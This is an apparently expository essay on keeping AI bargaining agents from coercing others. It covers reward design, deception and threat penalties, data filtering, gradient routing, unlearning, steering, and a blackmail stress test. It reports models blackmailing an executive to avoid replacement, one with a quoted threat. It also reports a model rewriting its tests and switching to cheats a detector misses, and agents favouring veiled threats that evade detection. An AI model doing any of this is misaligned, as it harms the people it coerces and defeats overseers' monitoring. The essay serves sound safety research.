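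The shaper's score covers all five sets, so a move that loses points in the first set can still raise the total score if it makes the learner easier to exploit later. The shaper doesn't need access to the learner's internals.

Garcia Segura and colleagues ran this in several games. In Matching Pennies, one player wins whatever the other loses. In Chicken, each player can swerve or drive straight. Driving straight is best if the other player swerves but disastrous if both drive straight. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both try, while either can catch a less valuable hare alone. The table gives average points per round.

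| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 and −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 and 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper did better than any zero-determinant extortioner could. The learner could have earned at least 1 point a round by defecting, but ended up with 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less often but enough to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly less still. The learner probably kept cooperating out of habit, because cooperating had earned it points earlier. Longer training might have corrected this habit.

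In the Stag Hunt, most of the ordinary learners settled for hares, but the shaper, using the same algorithm as before, drew the other player towards the stag. Its reward gave no more weight to the other player's interests than before. Cooperation served its own interest because neither player can get the best outcome alone in that game. So the same skill can lead to cooperation or exploitation, depending on the game chosen for training. However, each shaper trained on only one game, so we can't tell from these results how a shaper trained on the Stag Hunt would act in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

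### Why adding up the payoffs can fail

A trainer can also keep the same game and change the agent's reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper in the Prisoner's Dilemma extra reward for mutual cooperation, and both players then cooperated in nearly every round. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this changes the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and the other player defects.

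The payoffs used earlier show why. Each row gives the shaper's reward for one outcome. The bonus raises the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which is consistent with the scores in the experiment.

| Shaper's move, other player's move | Own payoff | Sum of payoffs | Own payoff with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
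| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the shaper receives the sum of both payoffs, it does better in each round by cooperating, getting 6 rather than 4 if the other player cooperates and 4 rather than 2 if the other player defects. It would lose 2 points a round by punishing a defector. The other player still cares only about its own payoff, so it defects and gets 4 instead of 3. With the bonus, the shaper does better by cooperating with a cooperator (6 rather than 4) and defecting against a defector (1 rather than 0), so it now has a reason to stop cooperating when the other player does.

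The bonus is artificial, however. In the original payoffs, the cooperative shaper earned nearly 3 points a round, while the exploitative one earned nearly 4. A company that chose the cooperative reward would therefore earn about a quarter less from a naive learner. The loss may not matter if few opponents are so easy to exploit, but a company could find out whether it does by training both versions.

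### Rewarding reciprocity

Another approach is to reward an agent for helping those who have treated it well. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted a method called Advantage Alignment for this purpose. An advantage is the difference between how well a move turned out and how well the agent could have expected to do. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the other player, so that for agent A and partner B the strength of the update is roughly

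a + w × b × h

Here a is the move's advantage to A and b is its advantage to B. The number h adds up A's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting most, so it is positive if A has been doing well with this partner. The trainer chooses the weight w. With w = 0.5, some invented numbers give:

| A's recent experience, h | Advantage of the move to A, a | Advantage of the move to B, b | Update | Effect on the move |
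|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, +2 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | More likely |
| Bad, −2 | −0.5 | +1 | −1.5 | Less likely |
| Good, +2 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | Less likely |
| Bad, −2 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | More likely |

In the first row, A learns to make a small sacrifice for a partner who has treated it well, and in the last, it learns to make a small sacrifice to hurt one who hasn't. The formula doesn't distinguish between a partner who stops cooperating and one who attacks. In the games that Piche and colleagues used, an agent could punish only by keeping more for itself. If a game also let agents post false reviews, the same rule might teach an agent to do that.

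The most informative game, Trust-and-Split, has two players divide ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. Each player sees a private rock, paper or scissors card, and the player with the winning card values the coins more. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. If they tell the truth and let the player who values the coins more take all ten, they average 50 points each. If both always claim everything, they average 27.5.

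The study compared three types of agent. Greedy agents were rewarded for their own points, sum-trained agents were rewarded for both players' combined points, and reciprocal agents were trained with Advantage Alignment.

| Pairing | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum-trained with sum-trained | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum-trained with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
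| Reciprocal with reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal with sum-trained | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The sum-trained agents did best with each other but lost badly to greedy ones. The reciprocal agents gave up some of the cooperative gain but protected themselves well and discouraged exploitation. A new selfish agent trained against a fixed reciprocal one learned to cooperate. A selfish agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that hadn't trained on the game, learned to exploit it. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this.

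The last row of the table is less reassuring, because the reciprocal agents took more than half from partners who always cooperated. Reciprocity gives an agent a reason not to cheat someone who will retaliate, but it offers less protection to people who won't, and a person who bargains without an agent may well be one of them.

The method has been unreliable so far. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with a model from another family failed. The trainer also needs to know the other player's payoffs during training, which is easy in a simulation but hard with real customers.

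### Penalties for deception

The last option is to subtract points for unwanted behaviour. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this for deception, using a task in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. They measured whether the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs about the house further from the truth, using a language model to estimate those beliefs before and after. This score covers misleading statements that are technically true as well as false ones. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive statements.

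The table shows results for versions of Llama, with a higher misleading score meaning that the buyer ended up further from the truth.

| Model or training | Task reward | Misleading score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| First algorithm, rewarded for the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| First algorithm, rewarded for low deception only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
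| First algorithm, rewarded for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Second algorithm, rewarded for low deception only | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The most honest version misled buyers 77.6 per cent less than the instruction-tuned model. Abdulhai and colleagues say that this didn't significantly reduce task performance, although the task reward fell by about a quarter. Honesty may not have caused the fall, since training for the task alone produced a similar one. With the first algorithm, adding a reward for the task barely reduced honesty. Filtered fine-tuning also reduced deception, without lowering the task reward. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between conversations. All of this training also used one task. Still, a penalty for deception seems to work at least when the trainer can check statements against known facts.

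A trainer can't rely on the penalty for deception to stop threats. Suppose a bakery's agent tells a café it will post damaging reviews unless the café pays more, and means it. The café's belief about what will happen is accurate, so the agent's score for misleading the café doesn't rise. A bluff would raise the score, because the café would expect something the agent doesn't intend to do. The agent could therefore reduce its penalty by carrying out its threats instead of bluffing. Anyone who penalises deception in negotiations should penalise threats as well.

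### Penalties for pressure

To penalise threats, the trainer needs a detector and a large enough penalty. Suppose that putting illegitimate pressure on the other side gains an agent 0.4 points and works half the time. It gains 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on average. If the detector catches 60 per cent of attempts, whether or not they succeed, a penalty P costs the agent 0.6P on average. Pressure stops paying when

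0.6P > 0.20, which means P > 0.33.

A trainer might set the penalty at 0.4 to be safe, but the detector's 60 per cent catch rate is an average, and it will probably catch some kinds of pressure more often than others. Suppose 60 per cent of the attempts are open threats, such as "pay or I post false reviews", and the detector catches 90 per cent of them. The rest are veiled, such as "it would be a pity if bad reviews appeared", and it catches 15 per cent of them. The average is still 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60.

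| Kind of pressure | Average gain | Average penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat | 0.20 | 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Veiled threat | 0.20 | 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 | +0.14 |

Training will favour veiled threats over open ones. If the agent replaces every open threat with a veiled one, the detector will flag 15 per cent of its threats instead of 60. The trainer will see alarms fall by three quarters, even though the agent threatens as often as before.

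Raising the penalty above 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.33 would make the veiled threats unprofitable too. But if the detector wrongly flags one honest message in twenty, the agent would lose an average of about 0.07 points per firm but fair offer, compared with 0.02 at the lower penalty. The agent could also find a way to apply pressure that is even harder to detect, so the trainer would have to keep testing the detector against new kinds of disguised threats.

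In a simulation, where each side's payoff without a deal is known, the trainer can penalise any agreement that leaves the other party worse off than no deal. This check doesn't depend on wording, and it would catch the overpriced sales in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. The trainer would still have to check the messages, because a threat can raise the price without making the deal worse than no deal.

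### The missing evidence about threats

These experiments are good evidence that training agents to pursue their own gain can produce deception and exploitation. The main results don't include how often the trained agents made threats, so we don't know whether the same training produces coercion.

Most of the tasks also gave the agents no way to coerce anyone. A buyer could make an offer, accept, reject or leave, but couldn't damage the seller's business. It could write a threatening message but not carry out the threat. If opponents ignored such messages, training would have given the agent no reason to send them. An agent might never threaten anyone during training but start doing so once it has access to a review site.

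Liu and colleagues did test how the trained buyer responds to threats. When they told a seller to be aggressive and use threats and harsh language, the buyer still scored 0.50, against 0.13 for the best of the other models. This suggests that an agent can learn to resist intimidation through bargaining practice, at least when the threats are empty. The result doesn't show whether the buyer would use intimidation itself.

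The closest example of a learned threat is the shaper's behavior in Chicken. Early in training, the shaper began swerving much less often, and the other player learned to give way. This made a collision the likely result of resistance, much as a one-sided commitment would. But players in Chicken can't decline to play, so there is no baseline for telling whether the shaper coerced the other player or only drove a hard bargain.

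A more useful training game would give each agent a safe way to leave and a move that harms the other agent but also lowers its own payoff, like the attack added earlier to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trainer could then reward cooperation, allow an agent to withdraw from a bad partner, and penalise attacks and threats to attack. The risk is that an agent has to be able to threaten before training can teach it not to, so if the penalty failed, the game would have given the agent practice at coercion.

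### Can an agent learn from shared-interest games alone?

A trainer could avoid that risk by using only games in which everyone wins or loses together. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to build a shared score. In the video game Overcooked, players divide the work in a kitchen to deliver as many meals as possible. These games give practice in understanding a partner, communicating clearly and coordinating plans, and players can't earn extra reward by lying or making threats.

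Shared-interest games such as Hanabi are poor preparation for negotiation because all the players receive the same score. A Hanabi player can safely trust every hint, since a false one would also hurt the partner who gave it, but a buyer who trusted every seller this way would soon run out of money. These games also give an agent no reason to learn when to refuse a deal or how to keep a reservation price private.

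The closest evidence on shared-interest games comes from Piche and colleagues' sum-trained agents, which lost badly to greedy ones. Training agents on the sum of the payoffs turns Trust-and-Split into a shared-interest game. Training on Hanabi or Overcooked might produce different weaknesses, but neither game gives an agent a reason to learn to protect itself.

Training a language model on shared-interest games like Hanabi can avoid giving it practice at coercion, but won't remove what it has already learned about blackmail. Reducing that knowledge requires other methods, such as removing examples from the training text.

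The newer results partly support the argument by Dafoe and colleagues that agents learn well from opponents that are also improving. In another of the games that Piche and colleagues used, agents claim shares of hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Varied opponents helped in this game, but only in combination with a reward that encouraged reciprocity. Reciprocal agents that trained partly against earlier versions of themselves averaged 111 points. Without those earlier versions they averaged 83, about the same as greedy agents. Agents that trained against earlier versions but without the reciprocity term also averaged 83.

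Practice at purely competitive bargaining may not teach cooperation. In the SocialRL haggling tasks, any gain in one side's score is a loss to the other. The job contract task involves several issues, so both sides can gain by giving way on what matters less to them. Training on one of the haggling tasks lowered the model's score on job contracts from 0.479 to 0.371, while training on job contracts improved scores on four of the other five tasks. These scores measured only the agent's own result, so we can't tell from them how much the joint gains changed.

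Agents probably need some conflict of interest to learn whom to trust and when to refuse, but a mixed-motive game provides that without rewarding them for beating anyone. I therefore think the claim that agents need competition to learn cooperation is too strong.

A trainer could begin with shared-interest games, then introduce mixed-motive games with a reward for reciprocity. Dafoe and colleagues suggest a similar order, in which systems acquire the cooperative gains first. The order can affect the result. When Hua and colleagues trained one model on all six of their tasks in several orders, its final average ranged from 0.562 to 0.627. Later training also damaged some earlier skills. The model's haggling score fell from 0.61 to 0.49 during training on dividing goods, and recovered only partly when training on haggling resumed. Cooperative habits might fade in the same way if a customer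 later trained the system for profit alone.

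## Removing coercive skill from the data or the weights

To limit the coercive skill a language model picks up in pretraining, a developer can remove the relevant text beforehand, confine what the model learns from that text to a small set of weights and then delete them, or train the skill out of the finished model. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on scientific knowledge, such as facts about dangerous viruses, so their results apply to coercion only by analogy.

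A good method has to be selective and durable. Selectivity is the amount of coercive skill a method removes divided by the amount of cooperative skill it removes. A method that lowers a model's coercion score by 30 points and its cooperation score by 10 has a selectivity of 3. Durability is how much further training it takes to bring the coercive skill back. Durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

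### Filtering the training text

Data filtering removes chosen material from the training text before a model learns from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter had two steps:

1. A program searched each document for terms typical of the subject. It kept documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the total.
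2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and removed those it judged to be on the subject.

The strictest version skipped the second step and discarded everything the program had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test and showed no loss of unrelated knowledge. They also resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the forbidden subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Those 300 million tokens are still only about 0.05% of the 550 billion in the models' original training.

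Anthropic's own filtering had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a multiple-choice test where random guessing would score 25 per cent, the model's score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. The filtering therefore cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third, with no significant loss in general knowledge, science, prose or code. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

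They also found that a filter can perform better in testing than in use. Their best classifier at sorting made-up documents was a language model with written instructions. But when they added it to the filter as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons test than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the made-up documents didn't resemble real ones, or that harm was too subtle to define in a short set of instructions. A filter for coercion could have the same problem, since coercion is at least as hard to define.

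Filtering can also work on individual words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid medical words and phrases from their models but kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computing power. The word-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

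The effect grew with the size of the model. But when Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of the words, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Removing more text can compensate for these errors, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

### Confining a skill to weights that developers can delete

Gradient routing works better when labels are missing. In ordinary training, the model predicts some text, and the training program calculates each weight's gradient, or how a small change in that weight would affect the error. The program then adjusts all the weights. With gradient routing, a label on the text determines which weights can change.

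Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version called selective gradient masking, in work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Before training, they reserved a small set of weights, F, for the unwanted subject and left the rest, R, for everything else. In its simplest form, ordinary training replaces each weight w with w − ηg, where g is the weight's gradient and η sets the size of the step. Masking changes the rule as follows:

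| Text | Weights used to predict it | New value of R | New value of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | R and F | R | F − ηg |
| Labelled as something else | R only, with F set to zero | R − ηg | F |
| Unlabelled | R and F | R − ηg | F − ηg |

When training ends, the developer permanently sets F to zero. The second row prepares the model for this by training it to work without F.

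The third row allows for text that the labels miss. Once F has begun to handle the unwanted subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mostly F. Shilov and colleagues showed this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleting its Spanish. They had left about 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, unlabelled. Afterwards, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount.

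In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the model retained less biology than models trained on filtered text. It also retained more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than a model trained on text from which a strict filter had removed those subjects too. Training needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same general knowledge. These models were tiny by current standards, but a related method has worked on larger ones.

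Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with a removable module for each sensitive subject, namely virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering the training data did, and retraining restored the subject about as slowly. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had a larger effect on its subject as model size increased, while the loss on other subjects stayed small.

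Modules also let a developer offer different versions of the same model. For example, a bank's fraud team could use a version with knowledge of extortion, while the public used one without it.

### Deleting a habit learned through practice

Gradient routing can also help with the veiled threats an agent may learn when a trainer penalises open ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a model that learned to cheat at number puzzles.

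Ward and colleagues asked a model to write a short program that reached a target number, and rewarded it if the program passed a test. The model could also rewrite the test. It had three ways to cheat, and the detector recognised only one. When they penalised the cheating that the detector caught, the model stopped using that method and cheated in another way in about 26 per cent of attempts.

Ward and colleagues then left the reward unchanged and added two sets of new weights, one to keep and one to delete. Attempts that the detector flagged changed only the disposable weights, while all other attempts changed both sets. The detectable cheat still earned reward, so training did not push the model to find a subtler method. The model also trained on coding problems that offered no way to cheat, with the disposable weights switched off. By the end, it used the detectable cheat in up to 38 per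 cent of attempts. When Ward and colleagues deleted the disposable weights, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. The model's success rate on honest puzzles was still about 16 percentage points higher than before this training.

The same method might work for a bakery's bargaining agent. The trainer would let open threats such as "pay or I post false reviews" succeed in simulation, store what the agent learns from them in the disposable weights, and delete those weights before release. This would avoid rewarding the agent for disguising its threats.

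However, coercion is harder to separate from bargaining skill than cheating is from puzzle-solving. An agent that makes a successful threat also practises reading the other side and sounding credible. If those lessons end up in the disposable weights, deleting the weights will remove some cooperative skill. The method also removes only what the agent learned in this round of practice, so it keeps the ability to threaten that it learned in pretraining.

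### Unlearning in a finished model

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a skill or body of knowledge from a finished model. One simple method minimises

L_keep − L_remove

where L_keep is the model's prediction error on text it should still handle well and L_remove is its error on the unwanted subject. Training lowers the first and raises the second. A more refined method, called RMU, pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction when it reads about the unwanted subject, and keeps the activity much the same for other text. Both methods need far less labelled text than filtering does.

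Unfortunately, the effects don't last. Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both measured how much retraining a model needed to match one that had never had anything removed. Shilov and colleagues report this in tokens of biology text, while Rathi and Radford report it as a multiple of the amount their unlearned model needed.

| Method | Biology removed (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine removed (Rathi and Radford) |
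|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 85 to 92 million | 1.5 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | not tested |
| Hiding individual words | not tested | 13 |

Unlearning was the weakest method in both experiments, but the advantage of filtering whole documents varied from 1.5 times to about seven times. A developer therefore can't assume that a figure from one subject will hold for another.

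*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) investigates why unlearning is so fragile. Some of its experiments are especially relevant to coercion because they removed a skill rather than a set of facts. The researchers took models that had learned arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The best unlearning method left the models with 80 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division. A little retraining brought the lost skill back.

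Lee and colleagues then took a model that could multiply and trained it to copy the answers of a model that had never learned to. Its answers came to match the other model's almost perfectly, including on multiplication questions, but with retraining it recovered the skill much faster than the other model learned it. Its weights still held something useful for multiplication that didn't show in its answers.

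The solution was to start with new weights. In distillation, a new model learns by imitating the outputs of an existing one. When Lee and colleagues distilled a model that had unlearned multiplication into one with random weights, the new model learned to add but was much slower to relearn multiplication. In some cases it was almost as slow as a model trained on filtered text.

Distillation requires training a whole new model, so Lee and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computing power. They partly scrambled the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then used distillation to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model, a milder version slowed the relearning of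 hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88 per cent. Lee and colleagues think longer distillation would reduce that loss.

The arithmetic result is encouraging because multiplication and addition could still be separated despite being closely related. But arithmetic problems are easy to sort, since each one shows or describes the operation it needs, and sorting negotiations into coercive and cooperative ones is much harder. A more capable model might also work out multiplication from repeated addition, just as it might work out how to make a threat from what it knows about people.

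### A commercial example: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company has also filtered the training data of a large commercial model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot had found material on hacking in the text for a later stage of training and in the tasks for reinforcement learning. It removed this material but kept general programming.

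The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5. The filtering therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, or about a tenth.

This may understate the effect, because the unfiltered version scored close to the maximum, where even a large difference in skill can change the result by only a few points. Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

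Even so, the filtered model is good at hacking. The US standards institute NIST tested the previous model, Kimi K3, on a simulated company network, and in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack by itself. NIST concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The Indian Express reports that the filtered model still outperformed K3 on Moonshot's own test.

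Moonshot's result is probably a better guide to removing coercive skill than the biology experiments. Hacking depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted its model to keep, much as coercion depends on the general social skill that a negotiator needs. Moonshot removed both the reading material on hacking and the practice at it, and the model still scored 81 per cent.

### From facts to skills

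None of these experiments tried to remove coercion, manipulation or deception. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive or scheme against people, but they haven't tried it. Whether filtering would work for coercion depends on what coercive skill consists of.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. They doubt it works for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything specific. Other teams had found that models trained on text with less toxic and harmful material were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour after safety training.

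A simple threat needs very little specialised knowledge. To threaten a café with false reviews, a bakery's agent has to know that the café values its reputation and how to say "unless you do this, I will do that". A model can learn that sentence pattern from harmless text such as "unless you leave now, I'll go without you". The agent usually learns what a particular café values from the café itself, for example when the owner mentions the lease, and no filter on the training text can prevent that.

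Filtering is known to be weak if the prompt supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models used it well. This weakness matters more in negotiation, because a negotiator almost always learns about the other side by talking to them, while a biology student may not have the right passage at hand.

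Filtering may achieve little when the unwanted text resembles the rest of the data. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and left out certain topics, including deadlines and time limits. A model that had never seen a deadline story still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model 65 per cent of the way through its training. We can't compare this directly with the seven-thousandth for medicine, because the models and measurements were different. But most threats, like deadline stories, use the same words and situations as other stories.

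A filter for threats would also remove a lot of useful text. Shilov and colleagues note that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 per cent of its targets, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was on the subject. Suppose that one document in a hundred teaches coercion and a filter catches 98 per cent of those. If 44 per cent of the documents it flags teach coercion, it removes 0.98 / 0.44 = 2.2 per cent of all documents. If threats are harder to recognise and only one in ten flagged documents teaches coercion, it removes 9.8 per cent.

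The filter would be most likely to discard contract law, labour history, diplomacy, crime reporting and novels by mistake, because threats appear in all of them. A negotiator needs much of this material to understand penalties, strikes and sanctions.

Filtering would also leave the model with fewer examples of the threats it has to recognise and resist. Rathi and Radford's work suggests that this is a serious problem for coercion, though it was less of one for medicine. Their word-filtered models could still tell medical text from other text because medical words were unfamiliar to them, and this made it easier to train them to decline medical questions. But they were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Threats are made of familiar words, so a filtered model couldn't recognise them by their vocabulary. It would also have to make distinctions at least as fine as that between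 neurology and infectious disease, such as telling blackmail from a creditor's warning of a lawsuit.

One way around this is to have a second model, trained on all the data, read incoming messages and warn the filtered agent about threats. Removable modules might provide both models from a single training run. The agent would still have to know how to respond to the warning.

Removal would probably also be less durable for coercion than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good biology text for retraining may be hard to get because experts have to write it, and they cite one research collection that cost more than $200,000, including its tests. But ordinary books and news stories are full of examples of coercion.

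### How much depends on practice

All of this applies best to crude threats. Skilled coercion is harder, because a blackmailer has to judge how much the victim can pay, make the threat believable and choose the right moment. If those abilities come from practice, a developer can withhold that practice even from a model that has read about threats.

The weekly bread order shows how much skill can be worth. Early delivery is worth 190 dollars to the café and costs the bakery 110, so without a threat the bakery can earn at most 80. Suppose the bakery threatens to post false reviews but doesn't know whether they would cost the café 20, 60 or 100 dollars, all equally likely. The café pays if the price is no more than 190 dollars plus what the reviews would cost it. If the café refuses, the bakery loses the sale and spends 30 dollars carrying out the threat.

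| Price demanded | Chance that the café pays | Bakery's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| $210 | 3 in 3 | $100 |
| $250 | 2 in 3 | $83 |
| $290 | 1 in 3 | $40 |

A bakery that can't tell how much the reviews would cost its victim does best by demanding $210, which raises its profit from $80 to $100. A bakery that can tell demands $210, $250 or $290 depending on that cost, and its profit averages $140. So $40 of the $60 it gains from coercion comes from understanding the victim, and withholding that skill would prevent most of the gain.

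General bargaining skill helps with both blackmail and honest bargaining, so the developer can withhold only the practice specific to threats, such as learning which threats people believe, how victims react and when to carry a threat out. Nobody has measured how much of a blackmailer's success depends on those lessons and how much on general bargaining skill.

Moonshot removed hacking text and hacking practice from Kimi's training together, so Kimi's scores don't show how much each contributed. If the practice did most of the harm, a developer could keep the law, history and fiction in the training text and focus on removing coercion from the reinforcement learning tasks. That would be cheaper, and the model would still be able to recognise a threat.

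Even then, a company that later fine-tunes the model for profit could supply the missing practice without meaning to.

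## Training the model not to use the skill

A developer can also leave a model's coercive skill in place and make the model less willing to use it. Because the model keeps what it knows about threats, it can still recognise one and warn its user, but it also has everything it needs to make one.

### Examples, preferences and principles

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on negotiations in which the agent gets a good price without threatening anyone. Developers can also use comparisons. A person or another model reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to train a preference model, which gives every reply a score. If two replies score a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the one that scores a is

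1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If "1.80 or I walk away" scores 2 and "1.80 or I post false reviews" scores 0, raters should prefer the first about 88 per cent of the time. The developer uses the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, so raters who confuse firm offers with threats will make the agent timid, as a mistaken grader would.

Another method is to write down principles and train the model on text that explains them, such as essays, advice or stories about an AI that follows them. The developer hopes the model will apply the principles to situations the examples didn't cover.

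### Steering with persona vectors

A developer can also change the model's internal activity directly. While a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes finding one by collecting replies that show the trait and replies that don't, averaging the internal activity for each group, and subtracting the second average from the first.

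With only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) for replies that contain threats and (1, 1) for replies that don't. The vector v is then (2, 0). To steer the model, the developer replaces its activity h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If h is (2, 4) and α is −1, the result is (0, 4). The developer can also leave h unchanged and measure how far it points along v, which may help detect a threat before the model writes it. Finally, the developer can add v while the model trains on text that might teach the trait, then leave it out afterwards, to reduce how much training changes the weights in that direction.

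The example replies with threats and those without should ask for equally high prices. If all the replies without threats are meek, v will capture firmness as well as threatening, and subtracting it will weaken the agent's bargaining.

Steering can have drawbacks even with a well-chosen vector. *TrustMI* (2026) steered six open models along a direction for how much an assistant trusts its user. The table shows the results for one of them, OLMo 3.1 32B.

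| Strength α | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.2% | 17.7 |
| −1 | 7.3% | 22.1 |
| 0 | 11.4% | 25.4 |
| +1 | 16.6% | 22.7 |
| +2 | 17.8% | 20.4 |

At −2, the model resisted most of the attacks that had worked before, but it lost about 30 per cent of its usefulness. A direction for threats might be easier or harder to isolate than one for trust.

### The blackmail test

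The best-known evidence on willingness to coerce comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025), which tested whether 16 models from several developers would blackmail someone. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that read and sent email for a fictional company and had the goal of serving American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle Johnson would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that Johnson was having an affair.

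Anthropic wrote the emails to make honest alternatives look hopeless. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive was unreachable, and anyone who might replace Johnson agreed with the plan. Many models blackmailed him without being told to. In an earlier version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 wrote: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

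The table gives blackmail rates over 100 runs for some of the models. In the version with only the replacement threat, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement shared the company's priorities.

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement threat | Replacement threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
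| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone. The models had the same compromising emails and presumably the same skill in every version, so the difference came from their willingness to use it. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate went from 80 per cent to zero when its reason for blackmail changed, so a single score can leave out large differences in a model's willingness.

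These rates don't rank the models fairly, because Anthropic had adjusted the scenario to provoke its own models. They also don't show how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use, where an agent usually has better options. Anthropic knew of no real case of such blackmail at the time.

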